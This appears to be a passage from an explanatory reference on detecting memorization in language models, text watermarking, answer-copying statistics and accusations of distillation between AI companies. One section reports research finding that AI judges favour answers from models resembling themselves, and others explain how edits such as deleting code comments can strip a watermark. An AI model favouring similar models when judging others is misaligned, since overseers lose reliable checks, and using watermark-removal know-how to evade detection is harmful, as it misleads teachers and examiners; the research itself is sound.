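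*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorization into three categories. A model recites a text that occurs many times in its training data, such as a famous quotation. It reconstructs one that follows a predictable template, such as a list of Roman numerals, and recollects one that it has seen only rarely, such as a secret key that appeared in one file. This reference calls reconstruction convergent output, because a model that has learned the pattern doesn't need the particular text. The categories rest on simple rules and can overlap. A common licence, for example, is both highly duplicated and full of standard legal phrases. Even so, an overall memorization figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it is reconstruction.

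The deletion experiment found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage without related text to learn from. But the models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. A stronger model can reconstruct more complicated patterns, so the share of completions produced without memorization may well be higher now.

In a second experiment, the same researchers tried to make models complete texts that a standard search would not find in the training data. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article and a blog post, that were too recent for the models to have seen. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text, for example by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters, and gave the models a little extra training on these versions. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to complete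 one of the texts word for word from versions with about half the tokens replaced at random.

A search for long shared runs of tokens can miss altered copies that taught the model the whole text, so a developer who finds no match can't rule out that the model learned the text in training. Meta's check for Llama 3 looked for overlaps of eight tokens, and OpenAI's for GPT-4 looked for overlaps of 50 characters. A publisher also can't prove that a model trained on its article just by showing that the model can complete it, because the model may have learned the words from a near-copy or from quotations elsewhere. In the second experiment, the damaged versions together contained all the information in the original, so an exact completion of a long, distinctive text still shows that the model learned it from somewhere.

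### Using probabilities instead of a yes or no

Greedy decoding can hide a text that the model knows well. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 45% at one point and a wrong token 50%, greedy decoding always takes the wrong one. An ordinary chatbot chooses tokens partly at random, so it would get past that point in 45% of attempts. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore asks how many attempts a user would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

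$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If the model's chance $q$ of producing the text in one attempt is one in a thousand, a user needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can instead calculate $q$ by running the model once on the real text and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token.

A high probability alone doesn't show memorization. Suppose two texts each have a 50-token suffix, and the table gives the probability each model assigns to a typical correct token.

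| | Per token, target | Per token, reference | Whole suffix, target | Whole suffix, reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard function | 0.98 | 0.97 | 36% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Distinctive passage | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | About 6 trillion |

The target model is about 70 times as likely to produce the standard function as the distinctive passage, but only the passage is good evidence of memorization. The last column is a likelihood ratio that uses the reference model to estimate the chance of a match without exposure to the text. A low probability from the reference model could also be due to its lack of skill, so the ratio is only as reliable as that model.

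Membership inference uses similar calculations to test whether a text was in the training data. This is a different question because a model can train on a text without becoming able to reproduce it. The simplest test measures the text's average surprise under the model and treats a low value as a sign of training. Like an AI-text detector that relies on perplexity, it can mistake ordinary predictable writing for what it is trying to detect. The chemist's sentence about washing a solution three times would look like training data even if she wrote it after the model was trained.

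A reference model that did not train on the text can correct for this by showing how predictable the text is without exposure to it. If the washing sentence averages one bit of surprise per token under both models, the difference is zero. A distinctive sentence that averages one bit under the target model and four under the reference model has a difference of three bits per token, which suggests exposure. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, point out that it is hard to know whether the reference model has memorized the text too. If it has, the difference shrinks and the test misses text that the target model trained on.

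### Song lyrics in Munich

A Munich court took the position that if a distinctive text is long enough, nobody needs a reference model to rule out coincidence. The case was brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (11 November 2025), concerns nine German song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

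GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. Without searching the web, ChatGPT returned altered but clearly recognisable lyrics. The models at issue were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by telling custom versions of the chatbot to act as experts on lyrics. OpenAI submitted a riddle to show how easily a user can steer a model. It had 13 questions, each answered by one word or number. One asked for six times six, and another asked for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed two lines each from two of the songs.

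The riddle is a good example of a text that is extractable but not counterfactually memorized. Any model that can answer 13 easy questions would produce those lines, even if it had never seen the songs. It is hard to see why the court took the riddle as support for its finding that the model had memorized the lyrics. The court's comparison with GEMA's prompts is more convincing, because those prompts named the song but gave none of the answers away, even when they told the chatbot that it was an expert on lyrics.

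The court then ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. Even if a model without access to a song could guess each word correctly half the time, it would reproduce 30 words in a row about once in a billion attempts. Small alterations don't change this much, since the model would still have to guess the remaining words. The argument is weaker for the shortest excerpts, and OpenAI objected that the fragments of two songs were too slight for copyright protection.

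There was also no dispute that OpenAI had trained the models on these lyrics, so the court only had to decide whether the models had retained them. The judgment describes comparing output with lyrics as a method for when the training data is known. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that the comparison was sufficient "even without knowledge of the specific training data", which could mislead someone whose case involves unknown training data. For those cases, the court mentions measuring the model's certainty with perplexity and entropy. Certainty would be poor evidence of memorization for a list of primes or a standard function, because a model can predict those with high certainty without having memorized any particular copy.

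The judgment isn't final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. LG München I (2026) has also ruled for GEMA against Suno, an AI music generator company. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again held that a model copies a work if someone can get the original back out of it, contradicting a British court's ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The courts disagree about whether a trained model legally counts as a copy, which doesn't affect the argument that long lyrics are very unlikely to appear by chance.

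### What an outsider can do

A newspaper that suspects a chatbot memorized one of its articles usually has no access to the training data, the model's probabilities or a suitable reference model. It can still compare the suspect article with articles the model can't have seen, such as those published after its training data ended. Suppose the newspaper takes 300 of these, prompts the chatbot in the same way for each and finds no match longer than 20 words. By the rule used for the chemist's baseline, the true rate of longer matches is probably below 1%. The newspaper has to turn off web search first, or the chatbot may look the articles up. It should also remove any new article that reprints or quotes older text.

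Old and new articles cover different events and use different names, which can make the old ones easier to complete even if the model never saw them. Hallinan and colleagues criticise a common test set for this reason, as it compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. They built a harder set from old and recently revised versions of the same articles' summaries, roughly matched for length. The newspaper could do something similar with articles it updates regularly, such as a guide to filing taxes.

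The wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of controls. If the newspaper pastes in the first half of an article, the model may be able to work out the second half from the names, facts and quotations in the first. It's safer to start with only the headline and date, as GEMA's lawyers gave only a song's title. But a failure doesn't rule out memorization, because some texts come out only when the prompt contains their opening words. The newspaper can try the article's opening next, provided it does the same with the control articles. It should also record every attempt. One success in 3,000 tries can show that a model memorized a distinctive text, but a short, predictable phrase is likely to appear by chance in that many tries.

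Hallinan and colleagues automate part of this process. Their method gives the model the start of a text, collects several continuations and measures how much each overlaps with the real ending. They favour the highest overlap, since a model is unlikely to accurately reproduce a text it hasn't seen. On the older Wikipedia test set, the method had an AUROC of at most 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, which is better than guessing but far too weak to decide whether the model trained on a particular article. A low overlap is even weaker evidence, because users can't extract any trace of most training texts.

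A match is evidence of memorization only if it is longer than independent work would produce. Official titles, quotations from press releases and standard phrases can lengthen a match without adding evidence, because their wording is fixed. The newspaper should exclude them before measuring the longest match, and do the same for the controls.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested another method that needs no reference model. They made small changes to a prompt, too slight to alter a person's answer, and increased them step by step. They hypothesized that performance falls abruptly if the model has memorized the content and gradually if it has learned the underlying pattern. They scored each case by the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps.

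Djiré and colleagues applied this test to eight code models and 19 benchmarks. Models scored 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of software bugs that researchers often suspect models have memorized, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-fixing benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the models generalise, but acknowledge that a large drop can also mean the model doesn't understand the task well enough to cope with the change. A small drop may be ambiguous too, because a model that has seen thousands of slightly different copies of a licence could probably recite it despite a few typos in the prompt.

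For a short function such as `rangeCheck`, an outsider may find no test that works. A modern model could write the nine lines from a description, and it would probably do equally well with newly written functions of the same kind. Its output would then match these controls about as often as it matches `rangeCheck`, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

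## Checking for a watermark in predictable text

The company that runs a model can add a watermark only where the model has a choice of words, and a short function such as `rangeCheck`, with nine lines of routine checks, offers few choices. A watermark in such a function could in principle be better evidence than a match, because the company adds it on purpose.

### How the green list leaves a signal

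In the watermarking scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed, the previous token seeds a random split of the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The simplest version bans red tokens, which causes errors in predictable text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but about half of all possible splits make "Obama" red, so the model would have to write something else. A model following this rule also could not produce a correct list of primes.

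The practical version makes green tokens more likely but still allows red ones. Before the model picks a token, the software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. With δ = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if "Obama" is red and starts with a probability of 99.9%, the model still picks it at least 99.3% of the time.

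If $G$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are green, and the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the text's score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. People who don't know the lists will average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If 75% of a model's tokens are green, the count is 150 and z is about 7.1, far above the usual threshold of 4.

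If the model had a real choice at only 40 of the 200 positions, about 30 of those 40 tokens would be green, and so would about 80 of the other 160, by chance. The count would be about 110, and z would be about 1.4. Even if all 40 free tokens were green, z would average only 2.8.

| Free tokens out of 200 | Expected green tokens | z | Length at which z would average 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 7.1 | 64 tokens |
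| 100 | 125 | 3.5 | 256 tokens |
| 40 | 110 | 1.4 | 1,600 tokens |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | No length is enough |

When the share of free tokens falls to a fifth of what it was, the text has to be 25 times as long for a watermark to be equally detectable. The chemist's methods paragraph has only 150 words, so a detector could easily miss a watermark in it.

### Missing rather than accusing

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news articles for 200 tokens each. At a z-score threshold of 4, the test found the watermark in 98.4% of about 500 continuations. All the misses were in the quarter of continuations with the lowest entropy. One was an ice-hockey report that listed the time in a string of time zones. In another, the model repeated a footballer's quotation from the original article almost word for word. That text had a z-score of −1.1, which means it had fewer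 green tokens than expected by chance.

Predictable text therefore causes similarity checks to flag people who copied nothing, but it mostly causes a watermark test to miss the model's output. Similarity checks count a common phrase as evidence because it is common. A watermark test counts whether the phrase is green, which the key determines regardless of how common the phrase is.

Suppose a student and a watermarked model both write the only sensible loop for summing an array. The test uses only the text, so both loops get the same score. The model couldn't favour green tokens, so the score depends on how many of the loop's tokens happen to be green, and the student isn't flagged merely for writing the same code. A human text also isn't flagged merely because models have memorized it. GPTZero flagged the US Constitution because models can easily predict it, but a watermark test doesn't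 measure predictability.

The calculated false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is an average over possible keys. Once a company has chosen its key, a given text gets the same score every time. If the standard FizzBuzz program happened to be unusually green under that key, the test would flag every student who submitted it, and thirty flags on identical programs would be a single coincidence. The company can look for such accidents by scoring common answers that people wrote before its model existed. A flag on a fully forced answer is also no evidence of who wrote it, because the model and the student would have produced the same text, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

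### When repetition breaks the calculation

The formula for z treats every token as a separate coin toss. But if the colour of "Obama" depends only on the word before it, "Obama" gets the same colour every time it follows "Barack". An article that repeats "Barack Obama" 20 times gets either 20 green "Obama" tokens or none, all from a single toss.

Suppose a person writes 200 tokens consisting of 50 different pairs, each repeated four times. The green count then depends on only 50 independent coin tosses instead of 200, so its standard deviation is 14.1 instead of 7.1. The chance that z exceeds 4 rises from 0.003% to about 1.6%. Few essays are this repetitive, but forms, tables and short programs can be. FizzBuzz repeats tests such as `i % 3 == 0`.

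Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, measured the effect on human writing. Their watermark works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so the same test works for models that divide text into tokens differently. They scored 6,000 English, Chinese and German passages, cut to 400 characters, under five keys. A threshold of 2 should flag 2.28% of human passages. When they counted every occurrence, it flagged 5.1% of the Chinese passages and 4.0% of the German ones, compared with 2.4% to 3.0% in three English collections. A threshold of 4 flagged 0.48% of the Chinese passages, about 150 times the nominal rate.

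Wang and Li attribute this to repeated sequences. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so the eight bytes that determine each score cover fewer than three characters, and the same eight bytes recur whenever a common phrase does. That may explain the Chinese figure, but not the German one.

The remedy is to count each combination of context and token (or byte) only once. With this rule, the rates at a threshold of 2 were between 1.9% and 2.4% in every collection, and no Chinese passage scored above 4. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) also drop repeats from the test for the watermark they developed at Meta. On a million Wikipedia passages, the test's false positive rate never exceeded the calculated one. Wikipedia isn't a hard case, however, so the same check on legal forms or beginners' programs would be more informative.

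Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suggest basing each token's colour on several preceding tokens, because longer sequences repeat less often. But edits then damage the watermark more, because if five preceding tokens determine each list, changing one token changes the next five lists.

Dropping repeats may not be enough, because real text can depart from a formula's assumptions in other ways. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes a watermark that carries a number, such as a user's identifier. The model's choices between the two lists determine points on a straight line, whose slope and height encode the number. The test reports a watermark if enough points lie on one line. Janas and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how often this would happen by chance, then ran the test on 6,791 answers written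 by people. In seven of eight settings, the test reported a watermark more often than the bound allowed. They attribute this to real tokens being neither independent nor evenly distributed, since people use some words far more than others.

Most of these excesses are small or rest on very few texts. In one setting, the bound was about 31 false positives and the test produced 32. Four others rest on one to three texts each. The most striking excess also comes from a single text. The bound in that setting was 9 in 100 million, so even one false positive among 6,791 answers was very unlikely. At the loosest threshold for each size of watermark, the false positive rate stayed below the intended 1%. The formula was therefore good enough for rough screening, but a company that advertises a rate of one in ten million should support that claim with tests on human writing.

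### Quoted, proofread and translated text

A watermark test can also flag a person for quoting a watermarked answer, even with quotation marks and a citation. Suppose a student's essay has 1,000 tokens, 300 of them quoted from a chatbot, and 75% of the quoted tokens are green. The whole essay then has about 575 green tokens and a z-score of 4.7. The test correctly detects the model's words in the essay, but a teacher who saw only the score might conclude that the model wrote the rest.

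A shorter quotation of 100 tokens would raise the essay's z to only 1.6, although the quoted passage alone would score 5. TextSeal's detector searches for such passages and requires stronger evidence when it searches more places. Sander and colleagues put a 400-token watermarked answer into longer and longer Wikipedia texts. Tests on the whole document stopped finding the watermark reliably beyond about 4,000 tokens, but the search still found it at 12,000. A search can therefore flag an essay for a shorter quotation, but it also shows the teacher where the watermark is, so she can check whether the passage is in quotation marks.

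Editing help has less predictable effects. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may carry its watermark even if its model, Claude, only proofread, formatted or translated it. The strength of the watermark depends on how many words Claude chose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in those corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so if the B1 learner wrote her essay about buses in her first language and had Claude translate it, the English version could be as strongly marked as an essay Claude composed.

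### Giving free choices more weight

A forced token adds noise to the count but no signal, so a better test would ignore it. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduced *SWEET*, a method for program code that marks and tests only tokens whose entropy is above a set level. In the example with 40 free tokens out of 200, the test would compare 30 green tokens with an expected 20. The score would rise from 1.4 to 3.2, which is still below 4.

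Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, proposed a smoother version called EWD, which gives higher-entropy tokens more weight. They calculated how often each test would miss a watermark in 200 tokens of low-entropy text at a threshold of 2. The ordinary test would miss the watermark 84% of the time, SWEET's test 42% and EWD's 33%. In theory, all three have the same false positive rate, because the weights don't depend on which tokens are green.

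Lu and colleagues then had StarCoder, a code model, solve two sets of Python exercises and had OPT-1.3B write news reports. They watermarked every text with the ordinary green-list method, so only the tests differed. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that each test detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Text | Ordinary test | SWEET's test | EWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python exercises (HumanEval) | 33% | 46% | 47% |
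| Python exercises (MBPP) | 12% | 41% | 57% |
| News reports | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Weighting helped a lot with code, but the best test still missed about half of the programs. Many of these exercises can also be solved in more ways than FizzBuzz can.

The weights also have a practical drawback, because entropy depends on the prompt, which whoever runs the test may not know. When Lu and colleagues replaced the original MBPP prompts with a generic one, EWD's detection rate fell from 74% to about 45% at a false positive rate of 5%, judging by the accuracy scores they report. An employer who receives a code sample may not even have the wording of the task, which a teacher would have for her own exercise.

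Sander and colleagues use similar weights in TextSeal and estimate entropy with a second language model. On ordinary explanatory answers, the typical chance of an equally high score in unmarked text fell from about 1 in 60,000 without weights to 1 in 1.6 million with a small model. Using the full model that wrote the answers lowered the chance to 1 in 160 million but raised the graphics memory needed from 1.4 to 50 gigabytes. Unlike these answers, a list of primes has almost no free choices, so it would contain hardly any watermark for the weights to help detect.

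### How little freedom a watermark needs

Better methods may make smaller choices usable. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, study watermarks that nobody can notice without the key and that survive changes to some of the tokens. Earlier schemes of this kind needed many tokens whose entropy grew with the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is on the order of 16 bits per token, as much as a free choice among all of them. Mazor and colleagues show that one bit, the entropy of an even choice between two words, is enough if a fixed share of the tokens in a long enough stretch of text have it.

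The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. It covers random substitutions in up to nearly half the tokens, but not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. It also doesn't help with answers that are very short or fully forced. The FizzBuzz program with five either-or decisions has only 5 bits in total, too few to count as a long stretch of free choices, and a token that can take only one value can't carry the watermark.

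Mazor and colleagues also show why no watermark in text this constrained can both survive every edit and avoid false accusations. If a model writes a long series of words, each either "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, a person can turn it into any of about half of all possible series by changing up to half of the words. Either some of those changes remove the watermark, or the test flags at least half of all random series.

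The risk to innocent people grows when a watermark is meant to identify a user. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, consider schemes that give each user a secret key that steers the model's choices. An innocent user's key fits a text with the same probability that the unmarked model had of writing it. For a program with 5 bits of freedom, this is 1 in 32, so among a million users about 31,000 innocent keys would fit. Li and colleagues conclude that the test should name someone only if the text is surprising enough. With a million users and a 1-in-1,000 limit on the chance of naming any innocent person, the text must carry about 30 bits of surprise.

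### SynthID-Text on factual answers

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. SynthID-Text changes the source of randomness rather than raising the probability of green tokens. It draws candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, then picks one using scores based on the key and the preceding words. If every candidate is the same token, it picks that token whatever the key is.

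Anthropic says that its watermark is sparser in factual passages because they leave less choice about the next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right answer is "Mathematica", so the watermark has no choice to influence. The same is true of the token after "2 + 2 =". Code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, though the watermark can appear in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. A student who deletes the comments from a FizzBuzz program might therefore remove most of the watermark without changing what the program does.

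This explanation is convincing but gives no detection rates for factual answers or code. Sander and colleagues prove a related result for the scheme that TextSeal builds on, which also changes only the source of randomness. They show that a marked text's expected score exceeds that of human text by at least an amount proportional to the text's entropy. That amount is zero for a fully forced answer.

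Anyone who receives a SynthID-Text result should also ask how the software produced it. It may have used a z-test, much like the green-list test, or a detector trained on sample texts. Sander and colleagues chose the z-test for their comparison because the trained detector has no controlled false positive rate and doesn't transfer well between kinds of text. Most teachers can't run either test on Claude's output yet. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the detector as a private preview for eligible organisations, including educational ones.

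### How to word a negative result

A negative result is strong evidence against a watermark only if the test usually detects watermarks that are present. In the example with 40 free tokens out of 200, a test with a threshold of 4 misses the watermark in about 99.6% of the model's texts and finds nothing in 99.997% of human texts, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. A teacher who thought it 50% likely that a model wrote the answer should lower that estimate only to 49.9% after a negative result.

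If all 200 tokens had been free, the test would have missed only about one marked text in 5,000. The same negative result would then lower the probability that the suspected model wrote the text from 50% to 0.02%, but only if that model added this watermark and nobody had rewritten the text. Anthropic notes that a text may have no detectable watermark because it is short, heavily edited or from a model that didn't yet support marking.

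A negative result also applies only to models whose watermark the test can read. Each company has its own key, and Wang and Li found that some tests do no better than guessing if they split the text into tokens differently from the model. Trying many keys or ways of splitting the text could solve this, but each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. Six independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would flag nearly 6% of human-written texts unless the examiner raised the threshold.

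A report on a forced answer could therefore read: "The test found no Claude watermark. In an answer this predictable, it would probably find none even if Claude had written every word." It should avoid phrases such as "passed the AI check" or "confirmed human".

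## Attributing an output to a particular source

When an answer is too predictable to carry a watermark, its mistakes may still reveal its source. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a shared unusual mistake is better evidence of a common source than a shared right answer. Examiners have used this reasoning for decades to catch copying. AI companies now face a similar problem when they suspect that a rival trained its model on their model's output.

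### Forty right answers and eight wrong ones

Suppose two students take an exam of 50 questions, each with one right option and four wrong ones. Both answer the same 40 questions correctly and choose the same wrong option on eight others. Each gets one of the last two questions right, but not the same one.

If two students give the same 40 right answers and the same eight wrong ones, the right answers are weak evidence of copying. When 95% of the class gets each of those 40 questions right, a match on one of them is at most 1.05 times as likely if the second student copied as if she didn't. This likelihood ratio rises to only about 8 for all 40 together. The wrong answers are much stronger evidence. Even if the second student was bound to miss those eight questions, she had only a one-in-four chance of picking the same wrong option on each, assuming the four wrong options were equally tempting.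 The ratio is therefore 4 for each question and 65,536 for all eight.

William Angoff of ETS compared several statistics for detecting copied answers in 1974. Assessment Systems' *Harpp, Hogan, & Jennings (1996): Response Similarity Index* describes a simpler one, which divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions on which the students differ. Harpp, Hogan and Jennings, who devised it, treated a score of about 1.0 or higher as a strong sign of copying. These two students gave 8 identical wrong answers and differed on 2 questions, so they score 4. But the index doesn't give the probability of such a score among honest students.

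Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, calculates that probability. Two students match on a question if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way:

$$m = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\sum_t w_t^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the students' chances of getting the question right, and $w_t$ is the share of wrong answers that go to wrong option $t$. If both students have an 82% chance on every question and the wrong options are equally popular, $m$ is 0.68. They should match on about 34 of the 50 questions, but they matched on 48. An honest pair would match on 48 or more about once in 775,000 times. In a class of 200, which has 19,900 pairs, the chance that at least one honest pair would do so is at most 2.6%.

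If the eight missed questions were the hardest in the exam, an innocent match would be more likely. Wesolowsky therefore estimates each student's chance of answering each question correctly from the student's total score and the share of the class that got the question right.

In a real class of 348, this method flagged six pairs of students. The most similar pair shared 29 right answers and 18 identical wrong ones, and differed on only three questions. After allowing for all 60,378 possible pairs, Wesolowsky put the chance of such a match in an honest class at about 4 in 10 million. The seating plan showed that the students in each flagged pair had sat next to each other.

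Accused students most often reply that they had studied together. Wesolowsky answers that many study partners sit apart, so if studying together caused such matches, the program should often flag students who weren't neighbours. In about 40 classes, it did so once. This isn't conclusive, since the closest study partners may also choose to sit together. Stronger evidence comes from Harpp, who told Wesolowsky that these similarities disappear when a school randomises the seating and uses several versions of the exam, even though friends would still have studied together.

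If a student copies a perfect paper, there are no wrong answers to compare. Wesolowsky concedes that no purely statistical method can detect this.

### Manuscripts, maps and common mistakes

Scholars who reconstruct ancient texts from surviving manuscripts also rely on shared errors. Two manuscripts that have the correct wording may descend from the original by separate routes. If both leave out the same line, they probably descend from an earlier copy that left it out. But a scribe's eye easily jumps from one word to the same word further down the page, so two scribes can skip the same line without one copying the other. Scholars therefore give more weight to errors that scribes are unlikely to make independently.

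Some map-makers invent a street or a village to catch rivals who copy their maps. Rural's fictitious subscribers were the same kind of trap. But an invented place can reach a rival's map in other ways. In the 1930s, General Drafting put a made-up village called Agloe on its map of New York State. Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, which looked like copying, but Rand McNally said it got the name from county records. Somebody had seen Agloe on the earlier map and named a shop there the Agloe General Store.

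In exams, the most common innocent explanation for shared wrong answers is that many students hold the same false belief. Suppose that on each question, 70% of the students who miss it choose the same tempting option, and that both students in the example chose that option all eight times. The likelihood ratio for the eight wrong answers then falls from 65,536 to about 17. A badly written question can have the same effect, according to Clipfile's *SIDEBAR*, so Harpp also checks how common the shared wrong answers are.

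Wesolowsky's formula takes the popularity of each wrong option from the class's own answers, so it allows for mistakes that are common in the whole class but not for a mistake that one tutor taught to ten students. Linacre (1992), in *Catching Copiers*, recommends a non-statistical investigation as well, because copying is only one cause of very similar answers.

### When models make the same mistakes

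Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, apply similar reasoning to language models. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), subtracts the agreement to be expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

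The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. If every question has $k$ options and the models give the right one average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}.$$

This is Wesolowsky's formula if every wrong option is equally popular. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. The two students, who agreed on 96% of questions when 68% was expected by chance, would score 0.87.

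Accuracy has a large effect on CAPA. Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. Their CAPA is 0.85 if each is right half the time, but only 0.46 if each is right 90% of the time, because models that accurate would agree on about 81% of the questions by chance.

Goel and colleagues found that leading models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. They worry that a model supervising another will share its blind spots. When nine models judged the answers of others, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

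The trend also makes a shared mistake weaker evidence that one model learned from another. A positive CAPA doesn't show a common origin either, because the formula treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally tempting. Two unrelated models that pick the same wrong answers to trick questions will therefore score above 0. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the trend. When the key is wrong, two excellent models that both give the true answer appear to share a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

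Answers can converge even when a request is open-ended. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models repeat themselves and resemble each other. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the study reported just two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used rarer ideas. If two models both write that time is a river, the likelihood ratio for a shared source is at most about 1.2. If both call time a calligrapher, which only 20 answers did, the ratio could be as high as 37.

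Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. They instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still passed the original study's threshold for high similarity. The original study's same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains unexplained. Neither study collected human answers, which might also resemble one another.

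### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies say DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. They also accuse Moonshot AI of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, but object to how the companies allegedly got the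 data.

Much of the reported evidence concerns accounts and access: fraudulent accounts, single accounts used from many addresses, and resellers that hide where a request comes from. An earlier claim also concerned access. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model.

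An AI company's logs can show what someone asked its model, when, and what the model answered. This evidence doesn't depend on whether two models write alike, so convergence can't account for it. But investigators must still link the accounts to a company, which resellers make difficult, and show that the company trained on the answers instead of, say, using them to test its own model. Outsiders also can't inspect the logs, which are private.

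Other claims rely on style. Copyleaks (2025), which sells AI detectors, trained three classifiers on texts from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families. It attributed a text to a family only if all three classifiers agreed. It attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI and took this as a sign that DeepSeek might have trained on OpenAI's output.

Copyleaks reports a false positive rate of 0.04% for classifying texts. The relevant rate here is how often the method would wrongly link an independently trained model to OpenAI's. Nobody knows that rate, and measuring it would take a collection of such models. The announcement gives results for only one other model from outside the known families, Microsoft's Phi-4. The classifiers matched hardly any of its texts to a known family, which Copyleaks took as confirmation of Phi-4's "independent training". But Microsoft's technical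 report on Phi-4 describes GPT-4 as its teacher, so the method missed a model that had learned from OpenAI's.

A classifier's attribution also depends on which sources it can choose from. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it told the five apart with 97.1% accuracy. A classifier that can choose only among OpenAI, Claude, Gemini and Llama may attribute a text to OpenAI, but attribute the same text to DeepSeek once that is an option.

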